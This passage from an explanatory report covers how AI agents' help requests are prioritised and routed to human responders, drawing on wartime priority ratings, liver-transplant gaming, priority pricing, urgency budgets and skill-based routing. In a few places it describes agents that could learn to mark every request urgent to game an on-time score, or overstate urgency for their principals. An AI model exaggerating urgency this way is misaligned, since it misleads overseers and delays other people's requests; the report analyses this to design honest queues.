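| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.2 times as much as the theory's most informative outcome allows. They mostly reported a number close to the true state plus their bias, rather than a vague category. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made little difference compared with telling them that honesty mattered. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

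Claude answered all 15 questions about the rules correctly, GPT-4o answered 13, Gemini 10 and Llama only 1. Llama may therefore simply have repeated the number it saw, but leaving it out barely changed the results.

A constant upward shift in reported urgency does less harm in a queue than the theory suggests, because the order stays the same if every agent adds 0.12. The order can change when agents have different biases. For example, an agent at 0.50 that adds 0.12 goes ahead of an unbiased one at 0.60. A shift also removes differences at the top of the scale, where 0.90 and 0.98 would both be capped at 1.

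The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program trained on messages paired with true states. A help desk could correct for agents' biases in the same way, but only after someone established the true urgency of a sample of requests. The game also had no queue and no competing senders, and the four models are no longer the newest.

### Whether agents have a reason to exaggerate

Agents that all work for one operator have less reason to exaggerate their urgency than competing customers do. The operator bears the losses from every delay, so an agent that pursued the operator's interests would let the most urgent request go first, even if it came from another agent.

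If developers reward an agent for each task it finishes on time, and train it with a queue where marking a request urgent shortens the wait, the agent may learn to mark every request urgent. Its score wouldn't reflect the delays it caused other agents.

The motive to overstate urgency is clearer when agents act for different principals, the people or teams whose instructions they follow. A sales manager who wants quick answers can tell the sales agents to mark every request urgent, even if the agents have no motive of their own to do so.

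Agents can also overstate urgency without a motive. The chatbots that overrated the urgency of psychiatric cases, for example, had nothing to gain by it. Agents that raise trivial and serious problems in the same tone may also just be poor judges of urgency.

An operator can test for strategic marking by telling a random half of its agents that marks no longer affect the order of service. If those agents then mark fewer requests as urgent than the other half, some of the earlier marks were strategic. If both halves mark equally often, the agents are more likely misjudging urgency, and better instructions would help more than penalties.

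### Priority ratings in the Second World War

In 1940 the US government began rating military orders so that factories would fill the most important ones first. The original scale had the letters A, B and C, each with ten numbered bands (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996). Nobody could blame an official for a late delivery if the contract had an A-1 rating, so officials tended to give A-1 to everything. Main contractors, who could rate their own orders from subcontractors, did the same.

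In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA ratings above them. Manhattan District (1947), the atomic bomb project's own history, records that the project's rating rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, and attributes the changes to the "gradual inflation of priorities". President Roosevelt had put the project ahead of every other war program, but officials kept its general rating level with other construction to avoid attracting attention, though it could use AAA for critical orders.

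According to *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, manufacturers submitted as many as 130,000 applications for priority ratings a week in June 1942. Ratings did not expire, so an old one kept its place in line. A high rating became a "hunting license", a right to look for materials that might not exist. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 as high military priorities conflicted.

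Excess demand added to the problem of inflated ratings. In the first half of 1942 the government placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best earlier year. Some orders would have gone unfilled under any rating system, just as a pool of overseers that can answer 50 requests an hour can't keep up with 60. But factories should still have been able to tell from the ratings which orders to leave until later, and they no longer could. A help desk that adds "critical" above "urgent" can expect requesters to overuse the new label too if they can apply it just as freely.

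Ratings can rise even without self-interest. The Quebec experts who revised the ambulance codes had no patients of their own to favor, but they raised about four times as many codes as they lowered.

### Liver transplants before and after 2002

Until March 2002, US liver patients in intensive care went ahead of all others on the waiting list. Transplant centres could therefore move patients up by admitting them to intensive care. The University of Illinois eventually paid a $2 million fine. Newspapers reported that some of its intensive-care patients spent weekends at home and that one was in a restaurant when a liver became available.

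From March 2002, priority depended on a severity score calculated from three blood tests. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared about 5,200 transplants in the year before the change with 5,400 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker. The change was largest where several centres competed for the same livers:

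| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average severity score in intensive care, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average severity score in intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Judged by severity scores, intensive-care patients in competitive areas were less sick than those elsewhere before the change, and almost equally sick afterwards. This helps rule out the explanation that competitive areas had sicker patients.

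Snyder found no evidence that livers had gone to the wrong patients. Competing centres each seem to have moved their own sickest patients up, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out, but they did waste intensive care. A help queue might also keep more or less the same order if every team exaggerated its urgency to the same degree, but a team that stayed honest would lose its place.

Centres exaggerated urgency even though doing so meant admitting patients to expensive intensive care. The blood tests worked better because they are much harder to manipulate than a decision to admit someone.

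### Charging for priority

Haviv and Ravner credit Mendelson and Whang with a pricing scheme in which requesters do best by choosing their priority class honestly. The scheme charges each requester for the delay their choice causes others.

In the busy hour, with 10% of requests marked, marking one more request shortens its wait by 28.7 minutes. Marking can't change the average wait over all requests, so the others together wait 28.7 minutes longer. Almost all of this delay falls on routine requests, so the harm is about $30. If a mark costs $30, marking an urgent request is worthwhile because it saves $287 of waiting, but marking a routine one isn't, because it saves only $28.70.

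A fixed price of $30 works only while few requests carry the mark. When 60% carry it, marking saves a routine requester $61, so $30 no longer deters anyone. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (Haviv and Winter, 2020) analyzes this problem for a single server and customers with equal waiting costs. Over a wide range of fixed prices, nobody buying priority and everybody buying it can both be stable outcomes, depending on what customers expect of one another. To prevent this, the pool could recalculate the price from the current harm. At 60% the price would be about $66, again slightly more than a routine requester gains.

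Charging for priority achieves nothing if delay costs everyone the same. Haviv and Ravner studied customers who buy the rate at which they gain priority while waiting. When their waiting costs are equal, they all pay the same amount and the server takes them in order of arrival. If the server is busy 96% of the time, each customer pays almost as much as the wait itself costs them. A company that sells priority to outside customers might welcome this. Haviv and Winter designed a set of prices that maximizes revenue by getting every customer to buy priority, which gives none of them an advantage over the others.

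The main objection to charging for faster answers is that it favors rich principals. A team so rich that it treats ten dollars as others treat one would pay $30 to hurry a routine question. A small team with a real emergency might not have $30 left. Charging also fails if an agent's score depends only on finished tasks, because the agent has no reason to save its principal's money.

### Limiting the number of urgent marks

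An urgency budget gives each requester a fixed number of urgent marks instead of charging money for them. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how linking many decisions in this way can encourage honesty. If a requester can claim urgency only as often as urgent problems normally occur, a mark used on a trivial question won't be available for a serious one.

The number of urgent requests varies from week to week, so a fixed allowance of marks will sometimes run out. Suppose an agent submits 20 requests in a working week, each with a 10% chance of being urgent, and can mark two of them. It will have three or more urgent requests in about a third of all weeks. Over time, 26% of urgent requests will go unmarked, while in quieter weeks the agent can use leftover marks on routine questions. In the busy hour, urgent requests would then wait 8.6 minutes on average, much less than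 the 27 minutes when everyone marks everything but much more than 1.2 minutes.

With a quarterly budget of 26 marks, quiet weeks are more likely to offset busy ones. Only about 7% of urgent requests would go unmarked, and the average wait for urgent requests would fall to 3.3 minutes. These figures assume that emergencies occur independently and that agents don't waste their marks early in the quarter. If one failure causes several emergencies for the same agent, it could use up its marks within an hour.

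A budget of urgent marks can prevent an agent from flagging a real emergency. If a checkout page stops accepting payments after the agent has used its last mark, the agent's request joins the routine queue and waits half an hour. Overseers could let agents exceed their budget as long as a person checks every extra mark afterwards.

Budgets eventually did much of what the wartime ratings had done. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943, seven government agencies received fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminum to divide among their contractors. The agencies still asked for more than existed, but they had to fit their programs to what they got. Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute historians' frequent claim that the plan rescued war production, because the country was already beginning to cut back munitions production when the plan took effect. The plan is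 therefore weak evidence that budgets improve results.

A cap can also encourage people to be honest about how much they need. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies a planner who hands out supplies according to self-reported need, as a US nonprofit did with protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. If everyone gets what they ask for up to a limit, asking for too much only brings a surplus they don't want. In the paper's simulations, ignoring exaggeration could lead to much worse outcomes than using rules that keep people honest.

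The same rule might work for agents that request blocks of a specialist's time, if unused time burdens them. It can't stop requesters from overstating their urgency, because getting an answer sooner than they need it doesn't burden them.

### Checking claims

*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a public agency or company that hands out something scarce, such as housing or grants, and can verify claims of need at a cost. The best rule Chen and Li found is to give the next unit to the person in the queue who reported the greatest need, and to verify the claim only at that moment. Checking earlier could waste effort on people who later lose their place to someone else. Anyone who fails the check gets nothing.

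A responder who opens a request marked urgent is well placed to check whether it is urgent, but checks take time. If each check took a minute, checking all 4.8 requests marked urgent in the busy hour would lengthen the average wait for all requests from 27 to 48 minutes. Checking one in five at random would lengthen it only to 30. Responders could also check requests they have already answered during a quiet hour, since a penalty needn't be immediate.

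Random checks deter false urgency marks only if the penalty outweighs the gain. If the pool checks one mark in five, four false marks succeed for each one it catches. When 10% of requests are marked urgent, each success saves 29 minutes, so the penalty has to be worth at least 115 minutes of waiting. When 60% are marked, the penalty has to be worth about four hours and the pool has six times as many marks to check, so inflation is much easier to prevent than to reverse.

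Chen and Li assume that a check always reveals the truth. A false mark may be an honest ranking error, and if the pool punishes such errors, agents may stop marking real emergencies. Penalizing only repeated false marks would reduce this risk.

The pool could rank requests by facts in its own records, as the liver system did with blood tests, instead of checking agents' claims. But requesters can manipulate some records too. If blocked agents get priority, an agent could abandon its other work to count as blocked, much as transplant centres put healthier patients in intensive care to raise their priority. Facts the agent can't change, such as the date a contract expires, are safer to rank by.

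### Virtual accounts

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) argue in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* that asking each requester to rate its needs from 1 to 10 fails because one group's 7 may be another's 5, and because everyone may report 10. Their alternative uses neither money nor a common scale. They designed it for laboratories that share a computing cluster, but five teams sharing one responder would face a similar problem.

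Each team reports how many of its waiting requests rank in the top fifth by its own standards. The scheduler picks at random among the teams that report at least one, and the chosen team submits its most valuable request. For every pair of teams, a virtual account records how much one team's reports have changed the service the other can expect. A team whose reports have taken too much expected service from any other team has to report zero for a while.

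A team that reports honestly is unlikely to reach the limit, because its reports help and harm the others equally on average. Lin and colleagues compare each team's results with an ideal in which the responder answers the most valuable fifth of its requests. If unanswered requests lapse at once, no scheduler can guarantee all five teams more than 67% of that ideal. If requests can wait a long time, the best possible guarantee approaches 100%. Over a long period, Lin and colleagues' method comes close to giving a team the best possible guarantee, even if the other four collude against it.

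The guarantee gives every team an equal share of the responder's time, even though some teams may need much more than others. If the top fifth of one team's requests were stopped payments and the top fifth of another's were formatting questions, the scheduler would treat them alike. A real run of emergencies also looks the same as exaggeration in the accounts, so a team with an unusually bad week could have to report zero while its most serious requests are still waiting.

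## Sending requests to responders with the right skills

So far, every responder could answer every request, but in most organizations a firewall question needs a security engineer and a disputed refund needs an accountant. Skill-based routing sends each request to a responder trained for its type. Call centres use it because their employees speak different languages and know different products. Sisselman and Whitt's *Value-Based Routing and Preference-Based Routing in Customer Contact Centers* describes its aim as responding "properly as well as promptly".

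A manager first has to divide requests into types and decide which skills each responder should have. *An Introduction to Skills-Based Routing and its Operational Complexities* (Garnett and Mandelbaum, 2000) describes two decisions that then recur. The first is which responder should get a new request when several qualified responders are free. The second is which of the waiting requests, if any, a newly free responder should take. The priority rules described earlier help with the second decision, but they ignore skills, so the most urgent request may take up the only person who can answer another type.

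Engineers name the simplest layouts after the letters that their diagrams resemble.

| Layout | Who answers what |
|---|---|
| Separate specialists (I) | Each group answers one type |
| One flexible group (V) | Everyone answers every type |
| Specialist with a helper (N) | One group answers one type and the other answers both |
| Chain of overlapping pairs | Each responder answers two types and shares each of them with a different colleague |

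### How much speed a generalist can lose

Suppose 20 of the normal hour's 40 requests are about security and 20 are about payments, and the manager has six responders. Specialists need six minutes per request. The Erlang C formula gives the waits for separate groups of specialists and for a single group of generalists, who can answer both types.

| Arrangement | Service time | Average wait | Time until the answer |
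|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists per type | 6 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Two specialists per type and two generalists | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Six generalists, equally fast | 6 minutes | 0.85 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Six generalists, 20% slower | 7.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

Generalists shorten the wait, as pooling identical work does, but only if they are less than about 18% slower than specialists. A blocked agent also has to wait through the longer service time, so generalists save it time only if they are less than about 13% slower.

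Accuracy matters even more when stakes are high. Generalists who work as fast as specialists save 1.8 minutes per request. If a minute of delay costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $100, that saving disappears once generalists make 1.8 more mistakes per hundred requests than specialists do. If a wrong answer costs $10,000, one extra mistake in about 5,500 requests cancels the saving.

Training only two of the six people in both subjects achieves more than 70% of the reduction in waiting that training all six would (second row of the table). This assumes that each new request goes to the qualified person who has been idle longest. The other four can stay specialists, and the manager can choose to train the two who lose least by switching between subjects.

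### Chains of overlapping skills

With more than two types of request, the manager also has to decide which skills to combine. The best-known answer comes from a study of car factories, *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991), which simulated ten plants that could each build 100 cars and ten models with an expected demand of 100 each. Actual demand had a standard deviation of 40, and a plant lost sales when it could not meet demand.

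| What the plants can build | Models per plant | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own model | 1 | 853 |
| Five pairs of plants, each pair sharing two models | 2 | 896 |
| One chain through all ten plants | 2 | 950 |
| Every plant builds every model | 10 | 954 |

In the chain, plant 1 builds models J and A, plant 2 builds A and B, plant 3 builds B and C, and so on around the circle. No plant can build both A and G, but if demand for A is high and demand for G is low, the plants between them can each shift some production one model closer to A. The five pairs have just as many model assignments, but work cannot move from one pair to another. Without the link that closes the circle by letting plant 1 build model J, expected sales are only 929.

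A short calculation shows why long chains do better. Take m models whose demands vary independently with standard deviation σ, and divide them into K chains. Each chain has m ÷ K models, so its total demand has a standard deviation of σ√(m/K). If capacity equals expected demand, a chain loses about 0.4 standard deviations of sales on average. Over all K chains this adds up to

lost sales = 0.4 × σ × √(K × m)

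With ten models and σ = 40, one chain loses about 50 cars, five chains lose 113, and ten separate plants lose 160. The calculation is approximate because it assumes every plant in a chain can build every model in that chain, but its results are close to the simulation's.

Chaining helps less when demand for all the models rises and falls together. If demand for any two models has a correlation of 0.3, Jordan and Graves's fuller formula gives a loss of 97 cars with one chain, so chaining prevents about 40% of the losses instead of almost 70%. Agents' requests could well be correlated too, because one outage can produce security, payment and database questions at the same time and leave no responder with time to spare.

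The factory result needed testing in queues because requests can wait, whereas the factories lost any sale they could not make at once. Wallace and Whitt (2005), in *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing*, found in simulations that a call centre whose employees each have two skills, suitably combined, performs almost as well as one whose employees have every skill. Mazzuchi and Wallace (2004), in *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment*, found the same with 60 employees and four types of call, whether the centre was under light load, at its target load or overloaded. Both studies assume that people are equally fast with their first and second skills, so they don't show how much a second skill helps when people are slower at it.

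A chain also works in a pool as small as the one in the running example. Suppose the normal hour's 40 requests are split evenly among five types, and whoever becomes free takes the oldest request they are qualified to answer. The average waits for five equally fast responders are:

| Skills | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One type each | 24 minutes |
| Two pairs who cover for each other and one person alone | 13 minutes |
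| Two types each, in a chain | 6.1 minutes |
| All five types each | 3.3 minutes |

The second skill alone brings 87% of the reduction that full training would, and it can be closely related to the first. Jordan and Graves point out that no plant has to build both cars and trucks if one builds trucks and vans and another builds vans and cars. Likewise, a security engineer could learn to answer database questions, and a database engineer could learn to answer payment questions, without anyone having to master both security and payments.

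Usually more than one arrangement works well. In a case based on real vehicles and plants, Jordan and Graves got 94% of the benefit of full flexibility by adding six assignments instead of 110, and a different set of six worked equally well. A manager can therefore pick the cross-training that people find easiest.

### Helpers who are slower

A helper who is slower than the specialist can make things worse by helping too eagerly. In one of Garnett and Mandelbaum's simulations, an expert handles one call a minute about a company's main product. A colleague handles calls about a second product at the same speed and can also take main-product calls, but at half the expert's speed. On average, 1.235 main-product calls and 0.38 second-product calls arrive each minute. The expert can't keep up alone, but the colleague would need 47% of their time for the surplus and 38% for their own calls, so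 the two together should manage.

The expert and the colleague couldn't keep up when the colleague took a main-product call whenever one was waiting. After 5,000 minutes, about 700 calls about the second product were in the queue, because the colleague was taking calls that the expert would soon have reached and spending twice as long on each as the expert would have. Even at a somewhat lower load, the expert was idle more than 20% of the time while the colleague was almost constantly busy.

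Two rules prevented this. The first was for the colleague to finish their own calls before helping, but then the main product, which the company considered more important, lost its priority. The second was for the colleague to help only when the expert's queue had reached a certain length. A threshold of four waiting calls was enough to keep both queues from growing without limit. The second rule sometimes leaves a qualified person idle while a request waits, which would be wasteful if everyone were equally fast.

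A request is sometimes answered sooner by waiting for a busy expert than by going to a slower responder who is free. Suppose a security engineer needs six minutes for a firewall question, and a free generalist would need 20. If the engineer is busy and nobody else is waiting, the agent can expect the engineer's answer in about 12 minutes. With one request ahead in the queue, this rises to 18 minutes, and with two, to 24. The agent should therefore turn to the generalist only when at least two other requests are waiting. The threshold would be lower if it also accounted for requests that arrive later, because sending a request to the generalist shortens their wait for the engineer.

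### Fastest first, and who gets the breaks

When several qualified responders are free, fastest-server-first routing sends the request to whoever answers that type fastest. If one person would need five minutes and another seven, the agent gets its answer two minutes sooner. The rule only matters when there is a choice. At least one responder is free for 45% of requests in the normal hour, but for only 10% in the busy hour.

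Ranking responders by speed gives the fastest ones the most work. Even if the five people in the running example differ so little in speed that the ranking hardly affects the wait, the fastest is busy 89% of the time in the normal hour and the slowest 69%. Over eight hours, that leaves the fastest responder 53 minutes free and the slowest almost two and a half hours. A responder who notices this has a reason to slow down. The slowest responders also get less practice.

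The usual alternative is to give each request to the qualified person who has been idle longest. According to Mazzuchi and Wallace, call-centre managers use this rule most often and consider it fair because it evens out the number of calls. In the running example, everyone would be busy 80% of the time. A pool could use fastest-first for urgent requests and longest-idle for the rest. If only a tenth of requests are urgent, they would still get most of the benefit of fastest-first, and the work would be spread almost evenly.

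Giving each responder the same number of requests can be unfair when some requests are harder than others. If the strongest engineer gets all the hard questions, that engineer will work much longer than a colleague who handles the same number of requests for passwords. Equal working time is a better target when requests differ a lot in difficulty.

### Releasing a request after a set wait

The overflow rules described earlier for named owners also work for skills. The best-qualified responders get a set time to take a request before others can. Call-centre software commonly supports this. Cisco's *About Skills-Based Routing* describes a product in which the manager sets the skills each call requires and how long the system looks for a matching employee.

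A fixed time limit that works in normal hours may fail when demand rises. Garnett and Mandelbaum simulated a call centre with 35 employees, where a fifth of the callers were VIPs. At 1,000 calls an hour, the three arrangements below gave nearly the same waits, about 16 seconds for VIPs and 25 for others. The table shows the results at 1,500 calls an hour, for answered calls only.

| Arrangement | VIP wait | Other callers' wait | Calls that overflowed |
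|---|---|---|---|
| 20 employees for VIPs and 15 for others. VIPs may overflow after 6 seconds, others after 40 | 76 seconds | 76 seconds | 29% |
| 10 employees for VIPs, who take others after 120 seconds. The other 25 take all calls in order of arrival | 50 seconds | 81 seconds | 11% |
| One group, with VIPs treated as if they had called 15 seconds earlier | 66 seconds | 78 seconds | – |

In the first arrangement, almost every caller in the queue had passed the 40-second limit, so the reserved groups ended up doing the same work and VIPs lost their advantage. The second arrangement kept the groups' work separate, but it also changed how many employees each group had, so the longer limit may not be the only reason. The simulated employees were all equally good at every call. If their skills had differed, the first arrangement would also have sent many callers to the wrong people.

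The same would happen to help requests. With three specialists per type and 20 requests of each type an hour, 19% of requests wait longer than five minutes. At 24 an hour, 39% do. If requests were released to second-best responders after five minutes, up to about four of each type would be released in a normal hour and up to about nine in a busy one. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower because each release shortens the queue. A manager can avoid this by releasing only the requests that others can answer well, however long the rest have waited.

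### First responders who resolve or refer

A pool of responders can have a gatekeeper who sees each request first, resolves the easy ones and refers the others to specialists. General practitioners do this in many health systems, as do first-line staff at technical help desks. Robert Shumsky and Edieal Pinker published an influential model of gatekeepers in 2003.

Suppose a first responder costs $30 an hour and takes four minutes to attempt an answer, or $2 per attempt. A specialist costs $120 an hour and takes six minutes, or $12 per request. If only salaries matter, the first responder should try whenever the chance of success is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

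Delay changes the answer. If the agent is blocked at a cost of $1 a minute, the attempt costs another $4. Going to the specialist costs $12 for the specialist's time, $6 for the agent's time during the answer and $1 for each minute the agent waits for the specialist. With w for that wait, trying first pays if

chance of success > 6 ÷ (18 + w)

Trying a first responder before a specialist is worthwhile only if the first responder's chance of resolving the request is high enough. That chance has to be above a third when a specialist is free, but 13% is enough when the specialists' queue takes 27 minutes. A queue for the first responder raises the required chance, because each attempt also delays everyone behind it.

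Gatekeepers may make this trade-off badly if their pay rewards something else, and Shumsky and Pinker's model is mainly about how to pay them. Rewarding gatekeepers for the number of requests they handle gives them a reason to refer too soon, while rewarding them for the share they resolve gives them a reason to guess or to hold on to questions that need a specialist.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, extend the model to several attempts. A first responder works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the responder can try the next solution, make a "warm" transfer by explaining the case to the specialist, or make a "cold" transfer by passing the customer on without explanation. The best choice depends on how far down the list the responder is and how busy both sides are. Finding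 the best policy takes a lot of computation, but in their numerical experiments the simple rule of transferring customers once the waiting room is half full did almost as well.

Dada and colleagues found in a survey that customers preferred warm transfers, even when these meant a longer wait, and strongly disliked cold ones. An AI agent can easily resend its question and won't resent doing so, but a cold transfer still loses whatever the first responder learned. A specialist who doesn't know that two fixes have already failed may suggest them again, so a short note with each referral is probably worth the minute it takes.

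Dada and colleagues also consider a chatbot as the first responder. A company pays to train the chatbot, which can then take practically unlimited requests but can usually make only cold transfers. In some of their numerical examples, adding a chatbot improved service. Companies didn't necessarily employ fewer people, but the employees could spend longer on each customer before transferring them. These results depend on assumed wages and training costs, so they show that a chatbot can improve service, but not how often it does.

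### Routing patients' messages by content

Doctors' inboxes provide some of the closest field evidence, because patients, like agents, send written questions that vary widely in difficulty. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses software to label messages by content before they reach a physician. Nurses with triage experience labeled more than 20,000 messages to train the software. Its labels help direct messages to medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists or physicians.

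In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) examined 4.7 million messages sent in northern California over five months in 2023. Software gave at least one label to 78% of them. Of the messages that regional staff reviewed, they resolved 31.9% before the messages reached the patient's own physician. Some of these staff were physicians, so the figure overstates how much work moved to people with less training. The study had no comparison group and didn't check whether the answers were right.

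In the running example, if first responders resolved the Kaiser share (31.9%) of the busy hour's 48 requests, the five specialists would receive about 33, and the average wait for a specialist would fall from 27 minutes to about one. But the first responders would have to answer 15 requests an hour and also read the other 33, which at a minute each would take more than half an hour of staff time every hour. The arrangement saves money only if first responders are cheaper or easier to hire.

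29% of messages had two or more labels, most often a skin condition together with medication, so a single message may need two skills. Some types of message were also far steadier than others. The weekly share of messages about controlled drugs varied by about 4% around its average, while the share about flu vaccines varied by 96%. Specialists suit the steady types, but a pool also needs people who normally do other work and can help when a type surges.

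Simple written rules may also help. *Taming the In-Basket* (Hadeed, Ameling and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Michigan clinic that gave staff a guide to who should receive which kind of message. The clinic also issued general advice on handling messages and set aside one morning a week for a staff member to deal with them. Compared with two other clinics, messages per full-time physician fell by 16%, and messages copied to several people fell by 65%.

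However, the share of message threads that involved a physician stayed at 60%. The guide seems to have reduced how often colleagues passed messages around more than it relieved the physicians. The clinic also started with more messages per physician than the other clinics, so some of the decline might have happened without the guide.

Not every study finds a benefit. *Assessment of EHR Efficiency Tools and Resources Associated with Physician Time* (2024) compared 115 primary care physicians and found no significant difference in inbox time between those with and without message triage or shared message pools. Practices with the heaviest inboxes may have adopted these tools first, which would hide a benefit. Still, sorting messages may not save experts' time.

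### The legal duty to assign competent people

European Union law will also govern the choice of responder for some AI systems. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, says that deployers of high-risk systems (the organizations that use them in their work) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

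This duty was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed it. According to the National Law Review, it will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2028. The duty would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that writes a checkout page.

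Article 26 doesn't say how to measure competence or how quickly a person has to respond, but it does limit overflow rules. If a request from a high-risk system has waited ten minutes for a qualified overseer, it still can't go to whoever is free, because the person who takes it needs the competence to judge it and the authority to stop the system. The obvious backup is a second qualified person, trained in advance. If nobody qualified is available, the safer default is to keep the agent's action on hold.

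## Learning who answers which requests well

Skill-based routing depends on knowing what each responder is good at. Job titles give only a rough idea, since two accountants may have very different skills, and a new colleague has no record. A pool can estimate skills from people's answers, but it has to route requests while it is still learning. Researchers have studied this problem for years in crowdsourcing, where strangers do small online tasks for a few cents each. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) groups the methods by whether they are used to choose who gets which kind of task, which question a worker sees next, or how many people answer each question.

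### Assigning requests when skills are known

Suppose Ana answers 95% of security questions and 90% of billing questions correctly, while Ben manages 80% and 60%. One question of each kind is waiting, and Ana and Ben each have time to answer one.

| Assignment | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ana takes security, Ben takes billing | 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 |
| Ana takes billing, Ben takes security | 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 |

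Ana should take billing, although security is her best subject. Her lead over Ben is 30 percentage points in billing and only 15 in security.

With more people and requests, the task is to choose the assignment with the highest expected number of correct answers, without giving anyone more requests than they have time for. *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho and Vaughan, 2012) notes that standard methods solve this exactly if everyone's skills and the requests are known in advance.

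If some mistakes do more harm than others, the system should multiply each probability by the harm a wrong answer would do. Ana should switch to security once a wrong security answer would do more than twice as much harm as a wrong billing answer.

Sending each request to the best person available can leave a later request with someone less suited to it. If the security question arrives first, Ana gets it and Ben is left with billing, where he is weaker. The software can avoid this by subtracting a penalty from everyone's score for the kinds of request that other people could handle well. With a penalty of 0.10 on security only, Ana's security score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, below her 0.90 for billing, so she takes billing. Ben's security score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, still above his 0.60 for billing, so he takes security.

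### Learning skills from live work

Ho and Vaughan's algorithm, the Dual Task Assigner, estimates both the skills and the prices. It knows how many tasks of each kind need doing, but not who will do them well. It works in two phases:

1. For the first part of the work, such as the first 10%, it spreads people across all the kinds of task and records how well they do.
2. From these records it estimates each person's skill at each kind of task and calculates the prices. After that, each person who arrives gets the kind of task with the highest estimated skill minus price.

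To test methods of assigning tasks, Ho and Vaughan paid 612 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to sort pictures of ellipses into two groups. They had trained different people to look at length, color or angle. Everyone did every kind of task, so they could replay the data to see what each assignment method would have achieved.

When the tasks were easy, medium and hard, always choosing the task a person did best worked well at first. But skilled people did easy tasks early on, which left hard ones for people who couldn't do them. The Dual Task Assigner did better overall, though its advantage was small when each person was good at one of three equally common tasks.

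The method's performance leveled off after 2,000 to 3,000 arrivals. The five responders in the running example handle 320 requests in eight normal hours, so they would reach that range in six to nine working days. Fewer arrivals might be enough, because there are only five people to learn about. But Ho and Vaughan assume that someone can judge each answer quickly and accurately, which is often impossible for help requests. They also warn that the method can do badly if the most skilled people rarely appear.

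Learning who answers which requests well loses some correct answers, even when judging the answers takes no effort. If the pool randomly assigns 100 pairs of security and billing questions between Ana and Ben, about half of the pairs get the worse assignment. Each of those loses 0.15 correct answers on average, for a total of about 7.5. A pool that settled on the worse assignment without experimenting would lose 15 for every 100 pairs indefinitely. Low-stakes requests are the best ones to experiment with, provided they are similar enough to the important ones.

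### The cost of test questions

A pool can also test people with questions whose answers it already knows. Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013), in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, calculate how many it needs. To estimate someone's accuracy within t, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to ask

ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²)

questions of each type. For an estimate within ten percentage points 95% of the time, that is 185 questions. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer are usually enough. If Ana and Ben each answered 20 test questions on each subject, the results would still favor the wrong assignment almost one time in five. With 60 questions, the risk would fall to about 6%.

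If each of five responders answered 60 questions on each of two subjects, at six minutes per question, it would take 60 hours of staff time. In a normal hour, the five responders have only one hour of spare time between them, and they need most of that to keep waits short.

Testing workers helps only if they differ in ability. Ho and colleagues simulated 300 workers labeling 1,000 items, with 20 test questions for each worker and another 90 workers hired just to estimate the prices. The tests alone used 7,800 answers. When all the workers were equally good, the testing method did worse than random assignment with a clever way of merging answers. When half the workers were guessing, it did better because it stopped giving the guessers work after the tests. It also did better when there were two or three kinds of task and each worker was good at only one. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing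 Markets* (2013), a position paper, likewise reports that adapting assignments to earlier results helps when workers and tasks are diverse.

For a small permanent team, tests make most sense for new colleagues and for subjects where a mistake would have serious consequences. In other cases, checks on ordinary answers can show who handles which requests well.

### Judging people by comparing their answers

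If several people answer the same questions, their answers reveal something about their reliability even when nobody knows which are right. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, use this for yes-or-no questions. They send each question to several randomly chosen workers, give every worker roughly the same trust at the start, and repeat two steps:

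1. For each question, add up the answers, with yes as +1 and no as −1, each multiplied by the trust in the worker who gave it.
2. For each worker, add to their trust whenever their answer agrees with the total from the others, and subtract whenever it disagrees. A large total counts for more than a small one.

After enough rounds, a positive total means yes and a negative one means no.

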